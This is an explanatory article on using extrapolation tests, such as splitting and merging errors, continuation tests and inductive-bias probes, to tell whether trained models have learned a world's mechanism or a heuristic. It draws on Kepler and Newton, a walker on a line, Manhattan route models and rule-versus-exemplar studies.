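# Extrapolation as a test of whether a model has learned a mechanism or a heuristic

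## How can two models predict equally well and only one use the mechanism?

A model can predict what a system will do without using the mechanism that makes the system do it. The difference stays hidden while the model meets only familiar cases, so researchers who want to find it study how the model extrapolates: what it answers where its training did not settle the answer. The standard illustration comes from astronomy. Between 1609 and 1621 Johannes Kepler published three rules for the motion of the planets. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. And the period P of an orbit, in years, goes with its semimajor axis a (half the ellipse's longest width, in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun) as P² = a³. Later in the century Isaac Newton proposed a law of force. Two bodies with masses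 M₁ and M₂, a distance R apart, attract each other with the force

F = G M₁M₂ / R²,

where G is a constant of nature. From this law and his laws of motion, as OpenStax's *Newton’s Universal Law of Gravitation* explains, Newton could show that the only possible orbits were the ones Kepler had described.

Anyone who just wants to know where Mars will be next March can use either man's work. The two come apart when the question changes. Newton's version of the third rule is a³ = (M₁ + M₂)P², with masses in multiples of the Sun's. For the Sun and any of its planets the sum of the masses is so close to 1 that the factor vanishes, which is why, according to OpenStax, Kepler missed it. Now put an Earth-like planet at the Earth's distance from a star with twice the Sun's mass. Newton's formula gives it a year of 0.71 Earth years. Kepler's gives it a full year, too long by about three and a half months,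 and the planetary data held no hint of the error because every planet in them went round the same Sun. The same goes for force. With Newton's law one can work out how hard the Sun pulls on Mars at any point of its path, while a drawing of the ellipse contains no such quantity. (An ellipse together with its timetable does fix how the planet accelerates, so the two descriptions are closer relatives than the story makes them look. That will matter later.)

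Kepler's rules sometimes misplaced a planet by as much as a quarter of the Moon's width, and Newton knew seven different ways of calculating orbits, all about equally accurate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. Astronomers of the time argued over which method to prefer and could not settle the question by accuracy. The true orbits are not ellipses, because the Sun moves and the planets pull on one another. The law of force made the discrepancies informative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. When Jupiter and Saturn strayed from their ellipses, this was evidence of a force that the calculation had left out, whereas a departure from a merely fitted curve may be an accident of the fit.

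Much like those astronomers, anyone who trains a neural network has a method that works but cannot directly see why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits. Its predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But after some further training, the forces it produced followed no sensible law.

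### A walker on a line

Such a result is hard to interpret with orbits because nobody can check them in their head. Vafa and colleagues also used a much smaller world, which can illustrate most of the argument.

A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. At each step the walker moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put (S), choosing at random among the possible moves. Walls at the ends make L impossible at position 1 and R impossible at position 5. An observer hears the moves but never sees the walker. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa compares the set-up to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each jump.

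A *trajectory* is the list of moves in one run of the walk or, for a planet, a list of its observed positions. A *predictor* is a trained model that maps an input, usually the first part of a trajectory, to an output such as the next move. The *state* is the set of facts about the system at one moment that, together with any later inputs, determine what can happen next. The walker's state is its position. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planetary system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

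The observer has to work out the position from the moves, using a function called the *state map*, written φ. Here, φ starts at 1, adds one for every R, subtracts one for every L, and ignores every S, so φ(R) = 2, φ(R S) = 2 and φ(R R) = 3. The histories "R" and "R S" therefore share a state, but "R" and "R R" do not, even though both contain only R moves.

A *world model* is a set of states with a state map, plus the rules for moving between states where the dynamics matter. The *mechanism* is the rule that generates the data from the state, which here is "pick at random among the moves possible at the current position".

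Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the term differently. They reserve it for a representation of the state inside the network that some simple function can read out, and they leave aside the effects of actions. They have good reason to look inside the network, because a programmer could write a lookup table that predicts every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from the list of moves, and it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game. Extrapolation tests examine only behaviour, so they can't rule out such a table when a game is small enough to list in full. They become informative when the possible inputs far outnumber those that any training could cover.

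A *heuristic* is a rule that predicts well on familiar data by using features that merely go along with the state there. The crudest one for the walker uses the last move and nothing else:

| History | True position | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | R |
| R S | 2 | S |
| R R | 3 | R |

A rule of this kind has to treat the histories "R" and "R R" alike because both end in R, even though they belong apart. It can also separate "R" from "R S", which belong together.

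A rule can predict only legal moves without keeping track of the walker's position. Take the rule "after R predict L, after L predict R, after S predict S". A walker who has just moved right cannot be at the left wall, so L is possible. The same reasoning applies after a move left, and staying is possible everywhere. "Always predict S" does just as well. This matters because the share of top predictions that are legal is a common measure in this field. Vafa and colleagues report it for five types of network, all of which scored 100% on the five-position line.

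A finer score would distinguish the last-move rule from tracking the position. Suppose the predictor must give a probability for each possible move, and the score is its average surprise, in bits, at the walker's actual moves, so lower is better. Over a long walk, a predictor that tracks the position gets down to about 1.40 bits per move. The best possible score using only the last move is 1.56, hardly better than the 1.58 from always giving R, L and S a third each. So coarse measurement is part of the trouble with "high accuracy", but not all of it.

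### Why held-out data leave the question open

Developers usually test a trained model on *held-out data*, examples set aside before training and used only for scoring. This guards against memorisation of the training examples, but held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, which limits what the test can show.

Suppose all recordings of the walker stop after four moves. The walker is at position 4 at the furthest when it makes its fourth move, so no recording contains any trace of the wall at 5. One predictor uses the true line, and another uses a line that continues to the right forever. Both give the same probabilities for every move in every recording, so even a million held-out recordings would not separate them under the coarse score or the fine one. Their predictions first differ at the fifth move after "R R R R", where the first predictor gives R zero probability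 and the second does not.

The general statement is short. Let P be the source of the data, f a predictor, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows with the error. What training tries to make small, and what held-out data estimate, is the expected loss

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with the pairs (X, Y) drawn from P.

If two predictors agree on every input that P produces, this quantity is the same for both, even if they differ on other inputs. Predictors that rarely disagree on inputs from P are almost as hard to tell apart. If they differ on one input in 100,000, a held-out set of 10,000 examples has about a 90% chance of containing no input on which they differ.

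D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out scores. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit equally well. They retrained working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that sets a network's starting weights), and found that models with matching held-out scores behaved differently on tests built to probe them further. Underspecification is a property of the whole training procedure and its data, so scoring models more carefully on the same data will not remove it.

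A heuristic can even predict better than the better rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, some of which may have rested on information absent from the photograph, so a predictor that ignored them would have scored lower on held-out photographs but been more useful in a clinic. In a milder example, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained some transformers that came to encode the shape of an elliptical orbit and others that came to encode the force, and those that encoded the shape predicted better over long stretches.

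When several predictors fit the data equally well, which one a training run returns depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some functions over others. Every learner has one. Vafa and colleagues base their approach on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A method that does well in some world does so because it favours the functions that occur there. A learner should therefore favour functions of the position if it has learned the walker's world, and functions of the last move if it has learned the last-move heuristic. To find out which it has learned, one has to test it on a case that the data left open.

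### Three kinds of new case

"New" is a slippery word here, and a good deal of disagreement about these tests comes from sliding between its meanings.

A model may face *new trajectories of a familiar kind*, such as another walk on the same line or another solar system from the same simulator. Ordinary held-out scoring tests only these. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a *continuation test* that mostly uses such trajectories too, but compares histories in pairs. Without further training, it checks which later sequences the model accepts after each of two histories. After "R" or "R S" the walker can go right three more times, but after "R R" only two. The paper's main example was a set of transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their next turns on held-out trips were legal nearly 100% of the time, but their continuations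 did not fit together into any possible street map. For a model that has seen only shortest routes, some of those continuations will be unlike anything in training, so the boundary between this kind of case and the next is not sharp.

Most people take "extrapolation" to mean prediction under *conditions outside the training range*, such as a walk longer than any recording or a star heavier than any in the data. D'Amour and colleagues call tests of this sort shifted evaluations, because the test data come from a source that differs from the training source in some chosen respect. The researchers in the Manhattan study also ran one. They forced detours on the model by replacing some of its turns with other legal turns, then checked whether it still produced a valid route to the destination.

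The third possibility is *new questions about familiar trajectories*. In the force test on orbits, for example, the planet's path can be ordinary, but the model is asked for the force instead of the next position. Vafa says of the historical case in the MIT article, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." A network trained to output positions cannot output forces straight away, so the researchers first give it *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on a small set of examples with the new kind of answer. The *inductive bias probe* of Vafa and colleagues repeats this with many made-up questions. For the walker, one might label positions 2 and 5 with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and tell the model only that "R" gets a 1. A learner that goes by position will also give "R S" a 1, but has no information yet about "R R". A learner that goes by the last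 move will also give "R R" a 1. Both histories are ordinary, but labeling them is still extrapolation because the training labels did not determine the answers.

A *linear probe* is a simple linear model that researchers train to read a quantity such as force from a network's internal activity. Probing doesn't have to involve a new case in any of these senses, since the probe can run on familiar trajectories while the network performs its usual task. It gives evidence about what information the network contains rather than how the network extrapolates.

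## Why are splitting and merging errors evidence about what a model has learned?

Suppose a trained model answers questions about the walker by working out the position and using nothing else. Its answer to a history x then has the form

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the state map and g is some function that turns positions into answers. If two histories x and x′ lead to the same position, g gets the same input both times, so f(x) = f(x′). Read backwards, this is a test. A model that labels "R" with a 1 and "R S" with a 0 can't be answering from the position alone, whatever g is. It has made a *splitting error*: it gave different answers to inputs that share a state, although the answer should depend on the state alone. One clean splitting error refutes the claim that the model's answers to that question have the form g(φ(x)).

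The converse is also true. If, for every position, a model gives a single answer to all the histories that end there, we can define g as the list of those answers. So a model that never splits on any input behaves exactly like one that answers from the state. Its answers can still be wrong; for example, a model that always answers 0 never splits.

Different answers to two histories are a clean refutation only if the histories share a state and that state determines the correct answer. For example, "R" and "R S" share a state, but "How many moves has the walker made?" has a different correct answer for each. For questions about what can come next, the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the criterion for when two histories share a state. The model must also give the same answer when it gets the same history twice. If the answer is a number, such as a force, a network will give slightly different outputs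 for almost any two inputs, even if only in the sixth decimal place, so researchers have to decide how large a difference counts. In practice they measure a rate or a distance, which makes the result a statistical argument rather than a clean refutation.

Merging is weaker evidence than splitting, because giving two states the same answer is often right. For example, the walker can move left from positions 2, 3, 4 and 5, so even a model that knows the position perfectly must give the same answer to that question after "R" and after "R R". This is why Vafa and colleagues require only that answers for different states "typically" differ across many tasks.

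A *merging error* is a failure to separate inputs with different states where the true rule, or a range of tasks, requires it. The true rule for "can the walker go right three more times?" requires separating positions 2 and 3, since the answer is yes at 2 and no at 3. A range of random tasks can also require it. Suppose each position gets a random 0 or 1 in each of ten tasks, and the model is trained every time on labels that cover both positions 2 and 3. On average, half of these tasks label the two positions differently, and the chance that all ten label them alike is 1 in 1,024. A model that gives "R" and "R R" the same answer in all ten has therefore almost certainly merged them in at least one task that labels them differently.

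This works only if the labels cover both positions. A model trained only on a label of 1 for position 2 may also give position 3 a 1, under the assumption that neighbours tend to have the same label. That assumption is about g, so the result wouldn't show any confusion about φ.

### From unsettled answers to inductive bias

So far f has been a fixed function. Inferring what the learner tends to do from a few of f's outputs takes another step, and the no-free-lunch theorem is relevant to that step.

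Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example in which someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must specify a guess for seven situations (no bowls so far, two possible first bowls, four possible first pairs), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

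The walker's labels work the same way. If the only known label is a 1 for "R", there are four ways to label "R S" and "R R". For any pair of guesses, both are right under one of the four labelings, both are wrong under another, and exactly one is right under each of the remaining two. Guessing by position therefore does no better on average than guessing by the last move, unless some labelings are more likely than others.

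Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. He takes them to show that a learner's success on unseen inputs depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object more strongly to weighting all histories equally, because doing so assumes a world in which past bowls carry no information about future ones, where unsurprisingly no method learns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real problems are disproportionately simple, meaning they have short descriptions, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity in this sense.

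A more modest claim survives the criticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that for any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. The tests in this field need only this claim. When the labels leave an answer open, the learner's inductive bias has to determine it. A single answer may be due to chance, but the pattern of answers over many labelings shows what that bias is.

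A splitting error after fine-tuning is evidence about a model taught by fine-tuning, and the same model may extrapolate quite differently when it learns some other way. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. The model was given one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, and for one group the name always came before the description. It was then tested on whether it could give the names in that group from the descriptions. Its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the sentences, but nearly perfect when the same sentences were in its prompt.

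### How far should a splitting rate change someone's mind?

Write M for "the model has the mechanism", H for "the model uses a heuristic" and E for the test result. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

P(H | E) / P(M | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | M)] × [P(H) / P(M)].

The factor in the first brackets on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the result is under H than under M. A clean splitting error is the extreme case, where P(E | M) is zero and the ratio is infinite. Real results are noisy, so the ratio depends on how much noise one expects.

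Here is an example with invented numbers. A researcher tests 20 pairs of histories, each pair sharing a state, and the model splits 6 of them, or 30%. Suppose a model with the heuristic would split 40% of such pairs, and treat the pairs as independent. Someone who expects a model with the mechanism to split only 5% gets a ratio of

(0.40/0.05)⁶ × (0.60/0.95)¹⁴ ≈ 421.

If this person started out thinking M and H equally likely, the probability of the mechanism falls from 50% to about 0.2%. A second person with the same starting point might think fine-tuning is so noisy that even a model with the mechanism would split 25%. The ratio is then (0.40/0.25)⁶ × (0.60/0.75)¹⁴ ≈ 0.74, and the probability of the mechanism rises to 58%, because the observed 30% is closer to 25% than to 40%. A third person, who finds 5% and 25% equally plausible, averages the two likelihoods, gets a ratio of about 1.5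 and ends at 40%.

The same six splits can nearly refute the mechanism or slightly support it, depending on how much noise one assumes. More pairs would not help much. With 60 splits in 200 pairs, someone who assumes 25% noise would get odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of the mechanism, which is far too confident given that the 25% and the 40% were both guesses. It is better to measure the noise by fine-tuning the model twice on the same labels, with different random seeds, and counting how often the two versions give different answers to the same history. If they hardly ever do, most of the reason for assuming 25% noise is gone.

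The rival hypothesis's prediction, the other half of the likelihood ratio, also needs checking. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, checked it for a claim about GPT-2, an early language model. Jian and Manning had found that during training GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, before it distinguished verbs within a class. They took this order as a sign that it learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated a learner that stores each verb separately and cannot represent classes. Without noise, this learner showed the same order in 85% of runs. So even if a learner with real abstractions always showed this order, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

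### Two rules, one set of training data

Researchers studying language and category learning used this kind of test well before anyone applied it to orbits or street maps. They chose training data that two rules fit equally well, then tested on items where the rules disagreed.

English questions are a standard example. "My unicorn does move" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. Both a structural rule (move the main clause's auxiliary verb) and a word-order rule (move the first auxiliary verb) produce this question. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn that can sing does move." The structural rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?" and the word-order rule gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" On such sentences, a model scores 100% if it uses the structural rule and 0% if it uses the word-order rule.

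Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small transformers on this task, 80 for each setting, differing only in the random seed. In one setting, 90% of the sentences that could influence which rule a model learned favoured the structural one. Most six-layer models then scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models being too small to learn either rule systematically. An average of 70% over many models can therefore mean that most use the right rule or that none uses it systematically. Because models that differ only in seed can learn different rules, a splitting rate from one trained model can be strong evidence about that model but poor evidence about transformers in general.

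In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) turned the idea into a measurement, using a distinction from cognitive psychology. *Rule-based* generalisation uses the fewest features that account for the labels, while *exemplar-based* generalisation compares a new item with known examples on all their features. In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The test object is always a green circle, which never appears in training.

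| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Either |

In the partial-exposure condition the two purple objects show that shape doesn't matter, so a rule-based learner goes by colour. An exemplar-based learner finds the green circle as similar to the purple circle as to the green diamond. Colour plays the part of the state here, and a learner that calls the green diamond "dax" and the green circle "fep" has made a splitting error. The measure is a difference between two accuracies on the test combination:

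EvR = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure.

A value of zero means rule-based behavior, and larger values mean more exemplar-based behavior. The *feature-level bias* is accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus one half, and it measures whether one feature is easier to learn.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested EvR on learners whose behavior they already knew. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to the training points, scored high, and neural networks scored in between. They then trained a network to tell positive from negative film reviews, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When the word never occurred in training, the network got 84% of the test reviews right. When it occurred in training only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. A network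 with no preference between the labels would have scored about 50%, so some of the drop must come from "film" being easier to learn than sentiment, which the cue-conflict accuracy of 19.7% confirms. In tests on photographs of faces, however, EvR stayed above zero even for features that were equally easy to learn. In one of these tests, deleting all the blond women from the training data improved a network's recognition of blond men as men from 60% to 75%.

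Later results on neural networks are mixed. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on small transformers. Unlike the earlier networks, these were completely rule-based when they had learned the labels in training. The same kind of transformer was exemplar-based when the labels were in the prompt. With labels in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was barely rule-based.

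Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, attacked the problem from the side of the tasks. People and neural networks uncovered hidden patterns on a grid of tiles. Some patterns followed a rule, such as symmetry, and others closely matched the local statistics of the rule-made patterns without following the rule. People did better on the rule-made patterns and the networks on the imitations. (The networks had practised on each kind, while the people had a lifetime of looking at shapes.)

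*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) removed a block of neighbouring arithmetic problems from the training data and found that transformers failed on those problems, though they scored 100% when the removed problems were scattered at random. By contrast, *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that language models relied more on mathematical rules than people did in a game of guessing number concepts. People switched between rules and similarity.

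*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports the sharpest recent test. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step, and a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. Gray hid the correct output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training. Changing any single cell flips the output, so the patterns closest to the hidden one all have the opposite output, and Gray proved that standard similarity-based methods must get the hidden one wrong. Small transformers recovered the hidden output in 8 of 80 runs. After longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

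This result shows that transformers can do more than compare a new case with similar old ones. It is less informative about inductive bias, because the training data indirectly determined the hidden entry. A wrong guess for that entry leads to errors at later steps, where the model does get feedback. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps are enough to determine the answer.

### Lacking the state, not using it, or using another

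When a model fails one of these tests, it is tempting to conclude that it has no idea of the state. It may instead have the state and not use it for this task, or it may go by a different state. The walker shows how these come apart. Suppose the model's answers depend on some map ψ that need not be the true state map φ:

| What the answer depends on | "R" and "R S" (both at 2) | "R" and "R R" (at 2 and 3) |
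|---|---|---|
| Position | Always alike | Can differ |
| Which moves are legal | Always alike | Always alike |
| Last move | Can differ | Always alike |
| Position and last move | Can differ | Can differ |

A model that relies only on which moves are legal never splits a position, but it merges 2, 3 and 4, where all three moves are possible. Vafa and colleagues found a tendency of this kind in networks trained on such lines and on the board game Othello. A model that relies on both the position and the last move makes splitting errors even though it has the position exactly right. So a splitting error proves that something besides the state affected the answer, but not that the state had no effect. To find out which ψ a model uses, one has to look at which pairs it splits and merges, because an overall error rate doesn't show this.

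A control task is needed to tell whether a model has the state but does not use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) set up 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one fit the training labels equally well. It also used unambiguous control tasks to check that the models could learn a feature at all, and left out several grammatical features that the models did not encode. If a model passes the control but still follows the superficial feature when both fit, it has the grammatical feature but favors the superficial one. For the walker, the control would be a set of labels that only the position can explain. If the model needs only a few of them to label new histories correctly, it already had the position.

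The claim that a model lacks the state is the hardest to establish, because another task or another way of teaching the model might still bring the state out. Finding the state with a linear probe would count against the claim, but Vafa and colleagues point out that several different state maps may be readable from the same internal activity. The probe cannot show which one the model uses.

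## How can a trained model's continuations be tested?

The continuation test used by Vafa and colleagues compares the sequences that a model accepts after two histories. It needs no fine-tuning, but scoring it requires the complete rules of the world, so it suits worlds that can be written as a *deterministic finite automaton*.

Such an automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of moves Σ, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and move, and a set F of accepting states. For the walker on the line, Q contains the five positions plus a state called "reject", Σ is {L, R, S} and q₀ is 1. The transition function gives δ(2, R) = 3 and δ(5, R) = reject, and no move leads out of "reject". Since F contains only the five positions, the automaton accepts exactly the histories in which the walker never moves into a wall. The automaton is deterministic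 because a given move from a given position always leads to the same place, even though the walker picks its moves at random.

### Why legal next moves are a poor test

John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out in the late 1950s when two histories lead to the same state. Two histories belong to the same class if exactly the same sequences can legally follow both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some finite automaton accepts exactly the legal histories if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, so two of its states differ exactly when some later sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other.

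The walker's five positions all differ in this sense, because from position p the walker can go right at most 5 − p times in a row. But no single move distinguishes positions 2, 3 and 4, because all three moves are legal at each of them.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every possible history also gets all longer sequences right. This may not hold for a model that is only nearly right. They illustrate this with a game called cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

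Suppose a model ignores the board and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks. If all combinations count equally, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of states. Every move is legal in those states, so the model is right more than 99% of the time.

The *Myhill–Nerode interior* of two states is the set of sequences that are legal from both. The *boundary* is the set of sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at their last move. For one pair of Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30, while the interior contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves. A model can treat two such boards as the same state and still judge the legality of almost every sequence correctly, so the score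 should depend on the boundary alone.

### Scoring a model at the boundary

Let h₁ and h₂ be two histories that lead to the states q₁ and q₂. Write L(q) for the sequences that are legal from state q, and M(h) for the sequences that the model accepts after history h. The true boundary B comes from L(q₁) and L(q₂). The model's boundary B_M comes from M(h₁) and M(h₂) in the same way. With a backslash for "but not in", the two basic scores are

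boundary recall = |B ∩ (M(h₁) \ M(h₂))| / |B|

boundary precision = |B_M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_M|.

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The *sequence compression* metric uses pairs of histories that share a state. There are no real differences to find, so the model scores 1 if its boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 means a splitting error. The *sequence distinction* metric uses pairs with different states and reports both precision and recall. Low recall is the usual sign of a merging error.

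The walker is small enough to test by hand if the later sequences are limited to three moves. The compression test can compare "R" with "R S", which both end at position 2. The distinction test can compare "R" with "R R", which end at positions 2 and 3. The only sequence of up to three moves that is legal from 2 and illegal from 3 is "R R R", so it is the whole true boundary.

| Predictor | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
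|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts every S as a step right | 0 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Tracks the position, but on a line of six | 1 | No boundary | 0 |
| After R accepts only L, after L only R, after S only S | 0 | No boundary | 0 |
| Gives R, L and S a third each | 1 | No boundary | 0 |

The predictor that miscounts S has reached 2 after "R" but 3 after "R S", so it fails compression. Its boundary between "R" and "R R" consists of all eight three-move sequences of R and S, but only "R R R" is a real difference. The predictor with equal thirds passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, so a compression score means little without a distinction score.

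On the line of six, the predictor always tracks the walker's position correctly, but it puts the right-hand wall one position too far out and accepts "R R R" after both histories. Low recall can therefore come from a wrong rule about which moves are legal in a state, as well as from confusing two states.

Trained networks rarely give any move a probability of exactly zero, so deciding whether a model accepts a sequence requires a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above ε, and they mostly set ε to 0.01. With a very low ε, the model accepts nearly everything, which improves its compression score but sharply lowers its recall. With a high ε, it may reject legal but uncommon moves.

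The boundaries are usually too large to list, so the researchers sample. To test compression, they take a pair of histories, draw 30 continuations from the model after one, and check whether the model accepts every move of each continuation after the other. A single rejected move fails the pair. A pair that passes might still fail with more samples, so the reported scores are, if anything, too high.

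### Routes through Manhattan

For the Manhattan experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned the street map into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin and a destination, then a list of turns in eight compass directions, then an end marker. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. They trained separate transformers on three kinds of route:

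- *Shortest paths* connect the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014 (2.9 million routes).
- *Noisy shortest paths* connect them after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic (31 million routes).
- *Random walks* start anywhere and take random legal turns (91 million routes).

All three models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. The models also did very well on two older measures, the share of top predictions that are legal turns and the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

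| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The comparison itself partly explains the low recall in the first two rows. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would assign zero probability to a legal turn that leads off the shortest route, so it would reject many legal sequences even with a flawless map. Poor compression results are harder to explain this way, because two cars at the same intersection with the same destination have the same shortest route.

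The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. Its compression score was 100% when the test covered only one move ahead. The score also depended a good deal on the threshold, ε. In a smaller set of tests, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79 and left recall at 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model has an incoherent map at every threshold. That seems too strong for 0.0001, where the model comes fairly close to passing.

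Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the same model and found that the compression score depends on the destination as well as the two histories. At each of 60 intersections, they fixed two 12-move histories that ended there and changed only the destination. The model scored 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. Yet in 419 of 420 cases, they could read the correct intersection from the network's activity after both histories. By their account, the model had the right position where the two histories met and made its errors later, on long rides of a kind that was rare in training.

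The scoring rule magnifies such errors because every move in all 30 continuations has to clear the threshold. In the hardest condition the continuations had a median length of 85 moves, so 30 of them contain about 2,550 moves. If each move had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of falling short, only 0.999²⁵⁵⁰, or about 8%, of pairs would pass. In the easiest condition, where the median length was 17 moves, 60% would pass.

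### The reconstructed maps

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 pairs of places, had the model generate a route for each, and fed the routes to an algorithm that builds a street map over the real intersections. The algorithm draws a real street if one fits the model's turn. Otherwise, it adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets it follow the rest of the route furthest. It allows one street per direction at each intersection and limits how long a street can be.

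In the map for the random-walk model, some streets left an intersection facing northwest but ended up to the east, and others would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers took a set of correct routes and mislabelled random turns in some of them, matching the number of routes the model had got wrong. These routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

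The maps are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the sampled pairs of places were far apart. Beckmann and colleagues put the median distance at 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. However, Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from more typical pairs, where over 95% of routes were valid, and these maps contained impossible streets too. The algorithm also assumes that an illegal turn reveals a false street. If the model had a correct map but sometimes mistook one intersection for another, its illegal turns would also follow a pattern, and the algorithm would draw them as false streets. The control with random errors can't rule this out.

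### What happened under detours

A driver who knows the city can find a way around a closed road. In their detour test, Vafa and colleagues varied the share of turns they replaced, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the length limit. When they chose the replacements at random from the legal turns, the share of valid routes was as follows:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
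|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The results in the 1% column suggest that a single forced detour was enough to make most routes invalid. Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so at that rate only about a third of them (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%) would contain any detour, yet the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. For the noisy routes, which average about 52 turns, the same calculation gives 41%, and the share fell by 44 points.

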